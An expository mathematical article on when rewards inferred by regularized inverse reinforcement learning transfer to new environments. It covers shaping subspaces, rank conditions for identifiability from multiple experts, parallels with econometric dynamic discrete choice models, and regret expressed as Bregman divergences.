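# Transfer regret bounds for rewards recovered by regularized inverse reinforcement learning

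## What does it mean for a learned reward to transfer?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from an expert's behavior. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and ordinary reinforcement learning starts with one and finds behavior that collects as much reward as possible. People use IRL when they can demonstrate a task more easily than they can write down a reward for it. Many also hope that the inferred reward will be useful in environments where the expert never worked. Transfer regret bounds are theorems that limit how much an agent can lose, measured by the expert's true reward, when it maximizes an inferred reward in a new environment.

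Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a car. Engineers record one car in one city (the source environment), infer a reward from the driving, and want to use that reward to train the controller of a different car in a different city (the target environment). If the second city has icy roads, copying the first driver's braking would be dangerous, but the driver's aims (arrive soon, hit nothing) would still make sense. However, many rewards explain the same driving equally well, including some that don't express the driver's aims and only happen to produce the same behavior on dry roads.

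### Decision processes and occupancy measures

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process. It has a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, an initial distribution ν₀ over states, a reward r(s, a), and a transition law P, also called the dynamics, where P(s'|s, a) is the probability of reaching state s' after action a in state s. In the driving example, the state might include the car's position, its speed and the nearby traffic, while P depends on the road's friction and the brakes' strength. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes a reward t steps ahead count γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. The effective horizon H_γ = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter, which is 10 for γ = 0.9.

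A policy π gives, for each state, a probability distribution over actions. Once the agent follows a fixed policy, one can ask what share of its discounted time it spends in each state-action pair. These shares form the occupancy measure,

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries of μ sum to 1. It also puts rewards on a per-step scale. The expected discounted total reward, multiplied by 1 − γ, equals ⟨r, μ⟩, the sum of r(s, a)μ(s, a) over all state-action pairs. Value is therefore linear in μ, although it is a complicated function of π.

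Not every probability distribution over pairs is an occupancy measure. The time an agent spends in a state has to match the time it starts there plus the time it arrives from elsewhere:

Σₐ μ(s, a) = (1 − γ)ν₀(s) + γ Σ P(s|s', a')μ(s', a'),

with the last sum over all pairs (s', a'). Two linear operators shorten this. E copies a function v of the state onto pairs, so (Ev)(s, a) = v(s), and P averages it over the next state, so (Pv)(s, a) = Σ P(s'|s, a)v(s'). The flow constraints then read (E − γP)ᵀμ = (1 − γ)ν₀, together with μ ≥ 0. The set of solutions, M_P, is a polytope that changes shape with the dynamics. Dividing μ(s, a) by the total for state s gives back the policy, which we can write π^μ. If the agent visits every state, policies and occupancy measures correspond one to one.

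### Why the expert needs a regularizer

Without regularization, inverse reinforcement learning has useless solutions. Every policy is optimal under a constant reward, such as zero everywhere, so a constant reward is consistent with any expert's behavior. Geist, Scherrer and Pietquin (2019) pointed out in *A Theory of Regularized Markov Decision Processes* that this problem disappears when the agent's objective includes a penalty on its policy. The penalty, or regularizer, is a convex function h of the action probabilities, and the agent maximizes the discounted sum of r(s, a) − h(π(·|s)). They proved that if h is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction, each reward has exactly one optimal policy. For example, when h is negative entropy, the zero reward is consistent only with an expert who picks actions uniformly at random.

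*Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Jeon, Su et al., 2020) turned this observation into an IRL method. Earlier practical algorithms relied on Shannon entropy, but this method allows a wider class of strongly convex penalties. It searches for the reward that minimizes the gap between the best regularized score and the expert's. The minimum gap is zero when some reward makes the expert exactly optimal.

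In terms of occupancy measures, the forward problem is to maximize over M_P the objective

J(r, μ) = ⟨r, μ⟩ − h̄(μ), where h̄(μ) = Σ μ(s, a) h(π^μ(·|s)).

If h is convex, so is h̄, as *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) establishes for general convex penalties. The problem is therefore a convex program. Jeon and colleagues remarked that strict convexity need not survive the change of variables, but Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) proved in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it does. The answer depends on the domain. Over all distributions on state-action pairs, h̄ is not strictly convex, because it is linear between any two distributions that have the same policy but different state frequencies. M_P contains no two such distributions, since the policy and the dynamics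 together determine how often the agent visits each state.

For Shannon entropy the regularizer is h(p) = τ Σ p(a) log p(a), where the temperature τ > 0 sets its strength. The optimal policy is then a softmax,

π*(a|s) = exp(q*(s, a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(q*(s, b)/τ),

where q*(s, a) is the best regularized total the agent can obtain after taking action a in state s. Suppose there are two actions and one is better by 1. At τ = 1 the agent chooses the better action 73% of the time, and at τ = 0.1 about 99.995% of the time. An expert of this kind makes mistakes, and makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. The frequencies carry information about the reward that a perfectly consistent expert would hide: someone who always picks the better action reveals which one it is, but not by how much.

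This only works if the expert keeps trying every action. It will if h is steep, meaning that the gradient of h grows without bound as the policy approaches the edge of the simplex, where some action has probability zero. For example, the slope of τp log p tends to minus infinity as p tends to 0, so the expert always does better by moving a little probability onto an action it never takes. Convex analysts call a closely related condition "essential smoothness", and *Smooth Learning with Hard Constraints via Legendre-Regularized Policies* (2026) also requires it of its regularizers.

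The sparse Tsallis regularizer, h(p) = ½(Σ p(a)² − 1), is strongly convex but not steep. With two actions, the agent gives the better one probability (1 + d)/2 when the gap d between them is below 1, and probability 1 for any larger gap. A gap of 1 and a gap of 50 therefore leave identical demonstrations. Uniqueness of the optimal policy survives here, but the policy no longer pins down the reward as tightly as under entropy, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed in 2023. (Another member of the Tsallis family, with exponent 1/2, is steep.)

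With a steep regularizer, each reward has only one optimal policy, but each policy is still optimal for many rewards. For example, under entropy regularization, the expert's policy π^E is optimal for the reward r(s, a) = τ log π^E(a|s), because the optimal future value is then zero in every state and the softmax returns π^E. Geist and colleagues noted this solution and called it impractical. It can also transfer poorly, because it only restates the expert's policy, which depends on the dynamics in which the expert learned it.

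### Rewards that the source environment cannot tell apart

The exact description of the remaining ambiguity comes from work on helping agents learn faster. Designers often add bonuses to a reward to guide the agent, but the bonuses can backfire. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which a simulated cyclist received a bonus for riding toward the goal and no penalty for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that a bonus preserves optimal policies if it has the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for a move from s to s', where Φ, the "potential", is any function of the state. Along any trajectory these terms cancel except for the starting potential, so riding in a circle earns no extra reward. Without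 further assumptions about the decision process, the only other change that preserves optimal policies is multiplying the reward by a positive number. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later characterized the full set of transformations that preserve optimal policies.

Multiplication stops being harmless once there is a regularizer. Doubling the reward at a fixed temperature has the same effect on the policy as halving the temperature, and the expert becomes more consistent. Potential shaping stays harmless, and the flow constraints give a one-line proof. Averaged over the next state, a shaping term has the form (E − γP)v, with v = −Φ. For every occupancy measure μ in M_P,

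⟨(E − γP)v, μ⟩ = ⟨v, (E − γP)ᵀμ⟩ = (1 − γ)⟨v, ν₀⟩.

The right-hand side does not contain μ, so adding (E − γP)v to the reward shifts J by the same amount for every policy. The optimal policy and the gap in J between any two policies stay the same. We therefore cannot distinguish r from r + (E − γP)v using demonstrations from this environment, however many we have.

These harmless changes form the shaping subspace U_P = im(E − γP), which has dimension |S|. The full space of rewards has dimension |S||A|. The subspace contains every constant reward c, because setting v = c/(1 − γ) in every state produces it.

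*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) describes potential shaping as safe under arbitrary dynamics, which is true when the reward can depend on the next state s'. In the setting of transfer bounds, however, the reward depends only on (s, a), so the shaping term has to be averaged over s', and that average depends on the transition dynamics P. A term that is pure shaping in the source environment can therefore change the agent's incentives in the target environment.

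Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two states and two actions, each numbered 0 and 1, and γ = 0.9. In the source environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the agent does. Because actions don't affect the next state, a reward that depends only on the state cannot influence behavior, and U_P consists of exactly these state-only rewards. In the target environment, taking action 0 in state 0 keeps the agent there. Every other choice leads to state 1, which the agent can never leave. A reward for being in state 1 can now influence behavior, because the agent controls when it gets there.

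The shaping rewards of the target environment are quite different. One of them gives 1 for leaving state 0 and 0.1 for each step of waiting there. An agent that leaves at once receives 1, an agent that waits forever receives 0.1 × 10 = 1, and every plan in between also yields 1. In the source environment, the same reward would give the agent a clear incentive to choose action 1 in state 0. The two shaping subspaces are planes in a four-dimensional space of rewards, and they intersect only in the line of constant rewards.

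To compare rewards in a given environment, then, one should ignore the part of their difference that lies in U_P. The quotient distance does this:

‖[r] − [r']‖ = min over v in U_P of ‖r − r' + v‖₂.

The quotient distance between r and r' is the length of r − r' after projection onto the directions perpendicular to U_P. Suppose the expert's true reward in the two-state example is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, and the learner recovers its negative. The quotient distance between the two rewards is 0 under the source dynamics but about 1.51 under the target dynamics. (The paper prints the target dynamics with the roles of the states slightly different, but its reported figures match the version described here.) Principal angles, which generalize the angle between two planes, measure how far U_P turns when P changes.

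### Regret, source error and ε-transferability

Rewards matter here mainly because agents compute policies from them, so the natural test of a learned reward is the policy it leads to. For an environment P, a reward r and an occupancy measure μ, the regret is

SubOpt_P(r, μ) = max over μ' in M_P of J(r, μ') − J(r, μ).

It is never negative, and it is zero only for the optimal μ. The factor 1 − γ in the occupancy measure puts it in normalized, per-step units, and multiplying by H_γ converts it to a discounted total.

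Transfer bounds connect two uses of this quantity, and the roles of the rewards are different in each. The source error ε̂ judges the experts by the learned reward. If K experts act under the transition laws P⁰, …, Pᴷ⁻¹, and r̂ is the recovered reward, then ε̂ is the largest of the regrets SubOpt_{Pᵏ}(r̂, μᵏ), where μᵏ is the occupancy measure of expert k. With a finite set of demonstrations the learner cannot expect to bring this to zero, but it can make it small. The transfer regret judges the learned behavior by the true reward. Write μ̂_P for the occupancy measure that is optimal for r̂ in a target environment P, and r^E for the experts' reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call r̂ ε-transferable to a set of transition laws if

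SubOpt_P(r^E, μ̂_P) ≤ ε for every P in the set.

The same ε must hold for every transition law in the set, which may be a small neighborhood of the source or all possible transition laws. Exact transfer (ε = 0) requires conditions on the environments that cannot be verified from approximate data alone. The agent in the target environment uses the same regularizer as the expert, so the definition separates the effect of a wrong reward from that of a different temperature.

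In the two-state example, with τ = 1 and a uniform initial distribution, the negated reward has zero source error because both it and the true reward make the uniform policy optimal under the source dynamics. In the target environment, an agent with the true reward leaves state 0 with probability 0.79 at each step, while an agent with the negated reward leaves with probability 0.04. The paper reports a total discounted regret of about 4.81 for the second agent, or 0.48 in normalized units. More demonstrations would not have helped, since the negated reward already fits the expert's behavior perfectly.

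Someone who deploys a controller may care about plain reward and not about entropy. A bound on regret still says something about it, at a price. Let μ° maximize the plain reward ⟨r, μ⟩ in the target environment, and let μ be any other occupancy measure. Adding and subtracting the regularizer gives

⟨r, μ°⟩ − ⟨r, μ⟩ = J(r, μ°) − J(r, μ) + h̄(μ°) − h̄(μ) ≤ SubOpt_P(r, μ) + h̄(μ°) − h̄(μ).

The Shannon entropy of a distribution over |A| actions lies between 0 and log|A|, so h̄ lies between −τ log|A| and 0. The last difference is therefore at most τ log|A|, and

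plain-reward shortfall ≤ regret + τ log|A|.

When the regret is zero, this bound reduces to Geist and colleagues' result on how well the regularized optimum performs in the original problem. They state it for discounted totals, so their entropy term has an additional factor of 1/(1 − γ). With ten actions and τ = 0.05, the entropy term is 0.12 on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step has value 1.

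The extra entropy term does not shrink as the learned reward improves, and it can be much larger than the rest of the bound. For the negated reward in the two-state example, the bound is 0.48 + 0.69 = 1.17, which is useless for a reward that always lies between 0 and 1. The actual shortfall is 0.31. A lower temperature would reduce the entropy term, but it would also make experts closer to deterministic, which weakens the known transfer guarantees.

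### Standing assumptions

The basic bounds all assume that there are finitely many states and actions and that the learner knows the expert's regularizer. They also assume that the regularizer is strictly convex and steep, so the expert gives every action positive probability. Quantitative results need strong convexity as well, because their constants depend on the amount of curvature.

Every policy must also spend at least some fixed fraction ν_min > 0 of its time in every state. Without this exploration assumption, the reward in an unvisited state would not affect the demonstrations but could matter in the target environment. The assumption holds if the process can start in any state, because the flow constraints imply that the agent spends at least (1 − γ)ν₀(s) of its time in state s. For example, a uniform start over 100 states with γ = 0.9 guarantees ν_min ≥ 0.001. Such a start is easy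 to arrange in a simulator but less natural for the recorded car, because its driver does not begin trips in states such as a skid.

The final assumption is that all experts share one reward, and that each is optimal for it under the regularizer in their own environment. This is a strong claim about people because it treats the frequency of a driver's errors as an accurate measure of how much reward the errors lose, when some errors come from habit or inattention. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that their results extend to approximately optimal experts, with an additional error term that depends on how suboptimal the experts are.

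## When does a recovered reward transfer exactly?

The learner can fail even if it knows the dynamics and the expert's policy exactly, as if it had unlimited demonstrations. The negated reward in the two-state example showed this. Whether it fails depends on which rewards are consistent with the policy and whether the differences between them matter in the target environment.

### What one expert reveals

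The expert's occupancy measure μ maximizes ⟨r, μ⟩ − h̄(μ) over M_P. Because the regularizer is steep, every entry of μ is positive, so only the flow constraints restrict how μ can move. A small movement d respects them if (E − γP)ᵀd = 0. At the maximum no such movement improves the objective, so the gradient r − ∇h̄(μ) is perpendicular to all of them. The vectors with this property are exactly those of the form (E − γP)v, and therefore

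r = ∇h̄(μ) + (E − γP)v for some function v of the state.

The objective is concave, so every reward of this form makes μ optimal. The set of feasible rewards is therefore ∇h̄(μ) + U_P. This set contains the true reward r^E, so it equals r^E + U_P, and we say the expert identifies the reward up to shaping.

For entropy regularization, ∇h̄(μ) is τ log π(a|s), which gives

r(s, a) = τ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s'|s, a)v(s').

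Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved this formula and showed that v is the expert's value function, the best regularized total obtainable from each state. Any v is possible, and each corresponds to exactly one reward. A driver who slows down before a junction may dislike speed there or may dislike what tends to happen next, and we cannot tell which from the policy alone. The number of free parameters is consistent with this, since a reward has |S||A| entries, a policy has |S|(|A| − 1) free ones, and the remaining |S| are the values of v. Skalse and colleagues obtained the same result in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation*, and in 2023 Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extended it to all steep regularizers.

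They also showed that the ambiguity grows if the expert obeys a constraint. Their example has one state and two actions with rewards 0 and 2. With entropy regularization at τ = 1, the expert would choose the better action 88% of the time, but a safety rule caps this at 75%. A learner who doesn't know about the rule infers that the rewards differ by log 3 ≈ 1.10, while one who knows about it can conclude only that they differ by at least that much.

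A learner can always pick one feasible reward by convention. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, studies how quickly a least-squares choice can be estimated from data. Such a convention makes the estimation problem well posed but gives no reason to expect the chosen reward to be the expert's.

In a target environment P', two rewards have the same optimal policy exactly when they differ by an element of U_P'. So r̂ transfers exactly to P' if and only if r̂ − r^E lies in U_P'. Observing one expert under P guarantees only that this difference lies in U_P. Exact transfer is therefore guaranteed only if U_P is contained in U_P', which means the two are equal because both have dimension |S|.

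### Two experts and the rank condition

Now suppose that two experts share a reward but act under different transition laws, P⁰ and P¹. A reward consistent with both must lie in

r^E + (U_P⁰ ∩ U_P¹).

The intersection always contains the constant rewards, which are harmless in every environment. If it contains nothing else, the learner knows the reward up to a constant and can use it anywhere. Cao and colleagues called such pairs of environments "value-distinguishing". *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses potentials to describe when identification fails. The reward cannot be identified if shaping r with one potential in the first environment and another in the second produces the same nontrivially shaped reward.

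Checking this definition directly would mean searching over all pairs of functions. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with a matrix computation. Put E − γP⁰ and E − γP¹ side by side, which gives a matrix with |S||A| rows and 2|S| columns. Each block has rank |S|, so the intersection of the two subspaces has dimension 2|S| − rank. It has dimension 1, and so contains only constants, if and only if

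rank[E − γP⁰, E − γP¹] = 2|S| − 1.

As an example, take the two-state source environment as P⁰, and let P¹ be the environment that served as its target, now with an expert of its own. With γ = 0.9 the matrix is:

| State, action | E − γP⁰, column 0 | E − γP⁰, column 1 | E − γP¹, column 0 | E − γP¹, column 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.325 | −0.225 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.325 | −0.225 | 1 | −0.9 |
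| 1, 0 | −0.675 | 0.775 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1, 1 | −0.675 | 0.775 | 0 | 0.1 |

The last two rows are equal and the first three are linearly independent, so the rank is 3, as required. We can also watch the reward emerge. The expert under P⁰ chooses uniformly, which shows that the reward depends only on the state. The expert under P¹ leaves state 0 with probability 0.787. Since leaving and staying earn the same immediate reward, the log-odds of leaving, 1.31, must equal γ(v(1) − v(0)), and so v(1) − v(0) ≈ 1.454. Substituting this into the formula for r gives

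r(1) − r(0) = log(0.5/0.213) + 0.1 × 1.454 ≈ 1,

which is the true difference. The negated reward, which fitted the first expert perfectly, is ruled out.

The condition fails if the next state under P¹ is instead 0 with probability 0.25, whatever the agent does. One environment then spends most of its time in state 0 and the other in state 1, but the agent can't influence the next state in either, so both shaping subspaces consist of the state-only rewards. The rank is 2, and the second expert adds no information. If the action has even a tiny effect on the next state under P¹, the condition holds again, although Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed in 2024 that this helps little when the policies are known only approximately.

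Such failures are rare among pairs of transition laws. Rolland and colleagues drew random transition matrices with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was 35, as required, in all 100 trials. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in 2023 that pairs satisfying the condition are dense, meaning that some lie arbitrarily close to any given pair. When the dynamics are estimated from data, noise can therefore raise the rank and make a failing pair appear to satisfy the condition. Rolland and colleagues gave a test that accounts for this noise. If each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one in spectral norm, the true matrices satisfy the condition whenever the second-smallest singular value of the estimated side-by-side matrix exceeds ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor.

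The discount factor, like the dynamics, changes the shaping subspace, so two experts in the same environment can suffice if their discount factors differ. Cao and colleagues found that a single expert can be enough when there is a deadline, if the reward doesn't change over time and the learner knows the final payoff. The possible action sequences must also be varied enough in the states they visit. The expert's policy changes as the deadline approaches, which lets the learner separate immediate reward from future value.

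### Why a neighborhood requires identification up to a constant

In 2023 Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that a single expert does not suffice for exact transfer, even to targets close to the source. A neighborhood of the source dynamics P⁰ is the set of all transition laws within some fixed distance of it. However small the neighborhood, every feasible reward transfers exactly to all of it if and only if all feasible rewards differ from r^E by a constant.

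One direction is immediate because constants never affect behavior. For the other direction, a difference that is harmless for every P in the neighborhood must lie in every shaping subspace U_P, so it is enough to find two such subspaces that share only the constants.

The proof starts with an explicit pair of laws that may be far from P⁰. The states are arranged in a row, and the agent has two actions. Under the first law, action 1 keeps the agent in place and action 2 moves it one step to the right, except in the last state, where it stays. The second law swaps the two actions. A direct calculation shows that this pair satisfies the rank condition, and extra actions can only add rows to the matrix.

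Next, we mix a small proportion t of each law into P⁰. At t = 1 the matrix contains an invertible square block of size 2|S| − 1. The determinant of that block is a polynomial in t that is nonzero at t = 1, so it has finitely many roots, and the block is invertible for arbitrarily small values of t. When such a t is small enough, both mixtures lie in the neighborhood and their shaping subspaces share only the constants.

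With one expert and no restriction on the reward, the feasible set has dimension |S|, which exceeds 1 whenever there is more than one state. So one expert cannot guarantee exact transfer to a neighborhood. The theorem implies only that some feasible reward is not exactly right somewhere in the neighborhood, and the losses there may be small. It also assumes that the neighborhood contains every kind of small change, whereas an engineer may care about a much narrower set of targets, such as the same roads with different winds.

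### Transfer to one given environment

Rolland and colleagues worked out the condition for a single, known target P. Two experts guarantee exact transfer to it if and only if

U_P⁰ ∩ U_P¹ ⊆ U_P.

This condition can be written as an equality between the ranks of two matrices, which a computer can check. It holds exactly when observing a third expert in the target itself would not narrow down the reward any further. If it fails, some reward that fits both experts leads to a suboptimal policy in the target.

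This matters most when full identification is impossible. If part of the state, such as the weather, evolves independently of the agent and the rest of the state, Rolland and colleagues proved that no number of experts can identify the reward up to a constant, because we can add any function g of the weather to the reward. The agent collects the same expected total of g whatever it does, so g belongs to the shaping subspace of every such environment. For the same reason, the ambiguity in g does no harm in a target where the agent still can't control the weather.

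They tested this in a gridworld with 400 states, where each state records a position and a wind direction, and the wind pushes the agent one extra step. Experts under different wind distributions never identified the reward, but after four experts, further ones added nothing, and the recovered reward produced the optimal policy under a wind distribution that none of the experts had faced. They conjecture that the number of experts needed depends on how many values the wind can take.

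A second test used a standard model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates at random. With 400 states, full identification would have required a rank of 799, but the rank was 552. Even so, two experts facing productivity shocks with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04 were enough for exact transfer to an environment where the standard deviation was 0.6. The change in dynamics was large, but it affected productivity, which the firm could not control.

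### Restricting the reward

The other way to remove the ambiguity is to restrict the rewards the learner considers. If the learner considers only rewards in a linear space R, one expert leaves the ambiguity U_P ∩ R, which must contain only constants. The most common choice for R is the space of state-only rewards.

Two state-only rewards that fit the same expert differ by (E − γP)v, and this difference must not depend on the action. Since v(s) doesn't depend on the action, the expected next value Σ P(s'|s, a)v(s') must be the same for every action in each state. Cao and colleagues proved that one expert identifies a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when only constant functions v have this property. In the two-state source environment, actions have no effect, so every v has this property and assuming a state-only reward doesn't help. In the target environment, the agent in state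 0 chooses between staying there and moving to state 1, so v(0) must equal v(1) and one expert is enough.

Rolland and colleagues noticed that the same condition determines whether a learner can identify an unrestricted reward by observing two experts with different discount factors in one environment. If an expert is completely impatient (γ = 0), the shaping subspace im(E − γP) becomes im E, the space of state-only rewards. Assuming a state-only reward therefore gives the learner as much information as watching a completely impatient expert choose uniformly in every state.

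Fu, Luo and Levine (2018) used state-only rewards in adversarial IRL, an algorithm that learns a reward by training a classifier to tell the expert's behavior from the agent's. Their identification theorem requires that the dynamics link all the states. Two states are linked if the agent could reach either one in a single step from some common state, and chains of links must connect every pair of states. Cao and colleagues pointed out that this is insufficient on some readings of the theorem. If there is only one action, random transitions may link all the states, but watching the agent reveals nothing. They showed that linkage is necessary and sufficient if the transitions are deterministic, or if each state has as many actions with linearly independent effects as it has possible next states.

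An environment that alternates between two groups of states shows why linkage is needed. If we add c to the reward in one group and subtract c/γ in the other, the changes cancel over every two steps, so they never affect what the agent should do. In a target environment without the alternation, the same changes could greatly affect the agent's best behavior.

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) studied state-only rewards without regularization. Their learner has to observe the expert in several suitably chosen environments, and even then it recovers the reward only up to a constant and a positive scale factor. Entropy regularization removes the scale ambiguity because rescaling the reward changes the policy.

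The state-only assumption can be wrong. A driver who dislikes braking hard, for example, has a reward that depends on the action. Behavior can sometimes expose the mistake. A state-only reward has to satisfy

τ log(π(a|s)/π(a₀|s)) = γ Σ (P(s'|s, a) − P(s'|s, a₀))v(s')

for every state s and action a, where a₀ is a fixed reference action. With three or more actions, there are more equations than unknown values of v, and an expert with a different kind of reward will usually violate some of them.

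Other restrictions work the same way. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the learner can use a rank computation to check whether the features and the shaping subspace overlap. In the investment model, Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a combination of sales, remaining capital and new investment. This assumption made the reward exactly identifiable from the same two experts, despite the random productivity.

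### The same condition in econometrics

Economists faced this problem earlier, in models of dynamic discrete choice. For example, a firm might decide each year whether to stay in a market, or a farmer might decide whether to plant crops. The economist estimates payoffs from such choices and then predicts a counterfactual, meaning behavior after a change in policy or circumstances. The usual model adds a random shock to each option's payoff. If the shocks follow a type I extreme value distribution, the choice probabilities have the same softmax form as an entropy-regularized policy.

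Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, write the ambiguity in a form that is easy to compare. Let r_a be the vector of payoffs for action a, with one entry per state, and let J be a reference action. In the notation used here,

r_a = A_a r_J + b_a, where A_a = (I − γP_a)(I − γP_J)⁻¹

and b_a depends only on the dynamics and the observed choice probabilities. The payoffs of action J are free, one number per state, and they determine all the others. These are the same |S| degrees of freedom as in the value function v.

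Earlier work in econometrics had shown that behavior under a new transition law is "generally" not identified. The equation for r_a gives the exact condition under which it is. A shaping reward consists of an arbitrary vector w for action J and A_a w for each other action a. Two transition laws therefore have the same shaping subspace, as exact transfer from one expert requires, if and only if they have the same matrices A_a. In the two-state example, with action 0 as the reference, A₁ is the identity in the source environment but has rows (10, −9) and (0, 1) in the target environment, so the prediction fails.

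Applied economists often remove the ambiguity by setting one action's payoff to zero in every state. This is harmless in a static model, but *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) warns that in a dynamic model, predictions under new transition probabilities depend on the payoffs that the economist set to zero. As *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) recounts, Magnac and Thesmar showed in 2002 that choices alone cannot separate the discount factor γ from payoffs if preferences are unrestricted. The results above all assume that the learner knows γ.

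Restrictions on the payoffs help here too. Kalouptsidi and colleagues found that most published predictions about changes in a market's volatility or long-run average are identified under the parametric forms assumed in those studies, but would not be identified without them. This only helps if the assumptions are right. In a study of American farmland, Kalouptsidi and colleagues used resale prices as a direct measure of the value function, which choices leave undetermined. They used these prices to reject an earlier model's assumption that certain costs of switching land use were zero. Both models predicted the same response of land use to a lasting change in crop returns, but they predicted different responses to a rise in the cost of replanting, some in opposite directions.

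## How does an error in the reward become regret?

The conditions for exact transfer assume that the learner knows the expert's policy perfectly. With a finite set of demonstrations, the recovered reward is slightly wrong, and the expert looks slightly suboptimal under it. To work out how much this matters in a target environment, we need to convert regret into a distance between rewards, then convert that distance back into regret. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed in 2024 that regret lies between two multiples of the squared distance, and their transfer theorems depend on this result.

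### Regret as a divergence between policies

Write RL(r) for the occupancy measure that is optimal for the reward r in a given environment P. The first step is to express regret in terms of behavior alone. This uses a Bregman divergence, which measures how far a convex function rises above one of its tangents. For h̄ it is

D_h̄(μ, μ') = h̄(μ) − h̄(μ') − ⟨∇h̄(μ'), μ − μ'⟩.

The divergence is never negative, and for a strictly convex function it is zero only when the two points coincide. For the function x², for example, the divergence between x and y is (x − y)². Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that for a steep regularizer and every μ in M_P,

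SubOpt(r', μ) = D_h̄(μ, RL(r')).

The proof is short. Let μ' = RL(r'). By the definition of regret,

SubOpt(r', μ) = ⟨r', μ' − μ⟩ − h̄(μ') + h̄(μ).

Because μ' is optimal for r' and has only positive entries, r' = ∇h̄(μ') + (E − γP)v for some function v of the state, just as for the expert's reward. The shaping term (E − γP)v has the same inner product with μ' as with μ, so it cancels and we can replace r' with ∇h̄(μ'). The right-hand side then becomes the divergence.

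For Shannon entropy, h̄(μ) = τ Σ μ(s, a) log π(a|s) and ∇h̄(μ') = τ log π'(a|s), where π and π' are the policies of μ and μ'. Substituting these into the divergence, the terms that contain μ' on its own cancel, which leaves

SubOpt(r', μ) = τ Σ_s ν(s) KL(π(·|s) ‖ π'(·|s)).

Here ν(s) is the share of time that μ spends in state s, and KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) had already identified this weighted sum as the Bregman divergence of the conditional entropy.

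We can check the formula on the two-state example. In the target environment, both agents choose uniformly in state 1, so only state 0 contributes to the regret. The agent with the negated reward leaves state 0 with probability 0.04, and the agent with the true reward leaves with probability 0.79, which gives a KL divergence of 1.32. The agent with the negated reward spends 36% of its discounted time in state 0, so the formula gives 0.36 × 1.32 ≈ 0.48, which matches the regret found earlier.

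The weights come from the state visits of the agent whose regret we are computing. The agent with the true reward spends only 6% of its time in state 0, and weighting by its visits instead would give 0.08. A bad policy can have high regret because it keeps the agent in states that a good policy would quickly leave, and an average over the expert's states would give those states too little weight.

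In *On the connection between Bregman divergence and value*, O'Donoghue (2022) had reached the same identity by working with policies directly. O'Donoghue showed that the loss in each state from choosing the next action from π, then acting optimally, is the Bregman divergence of h between π and the optimal policy. Averaging this loss over the agent's visits gives the regret. The result holds for any differentiable, strictly convex h, as long as the optimal policy gives every action positive probability.

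If the optimal policy gives some actions zero probability, the averaged divergence is only a lower bound on the regret. For example, with the sparse Tsallis regularizer, one state and two actions, the optimal policy always picks the better action once the gap G between them is at least 1. An agent that picks the worse action 10% of the time then has a divergence of 0.01 from that policy, whatever the value of G. Its regret is 0.1G − 0.09, which is 0.01 for G = 1 but 4.91 for G = 50.

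It also matters that the divergence is between occupancy measures, because the visit-weighted KL is a Bregman divergence over them, so the tools of convex optimization apply. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* points out that it is not a Bregman divergence between policies, because it need not be convex in its first argument. *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs* (2026) uses the Bregman property over occupancy measures to show that separate policy updates in each state together solve a single optimization problem.

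### Regret as a function of the reward

The identity so far compares two policies, while a transfer bound has to compare two rewards. Let

f*(r) = max over μ in M_P of J(r, μ)

be the best regularized score that an agent can obtain with reward r. In convex analysis, f* is the conjugate of h̄ restricted to M_P. Suppose an agent has optimized its behavior for r, so that μ = RL(r), and the reward then changes to r'. If the agent carries on as before, its score changes from f*(r) to f*(r) + ⟨r' − r, μ⟩. If it optimizes again, it gets f*(r'). The regret is the difference between the two:

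SubOpt(r', RL(r)) = f*(r') − f*(r) − ⟨r' − r, RL(r)⟩.

The function f* is a maximum of functions that are affine in r, so it is convex. Its gradient at r is RL(r). The right-hand side is therefore another Bregman divergence, D_f*(r', r), with the arguments in the opposite order. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) uses the same duality to express the optimality gap of a suboptimal policy.

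Adding a shaping term (E − γP)v to the reward changes every score by the same amount, so f* is linear in the directions of U_P. We can therefore treat each class r + U_P of equivalent rewards as a single point. With a steep regularizer, these classes correspond one to one to the occupancy measures whose entries are all positive. Solving the reinforcement learning problem maps the class of r to RL(r), and the gradient maps μ back to the class ∇h̄(μ) + U_P.

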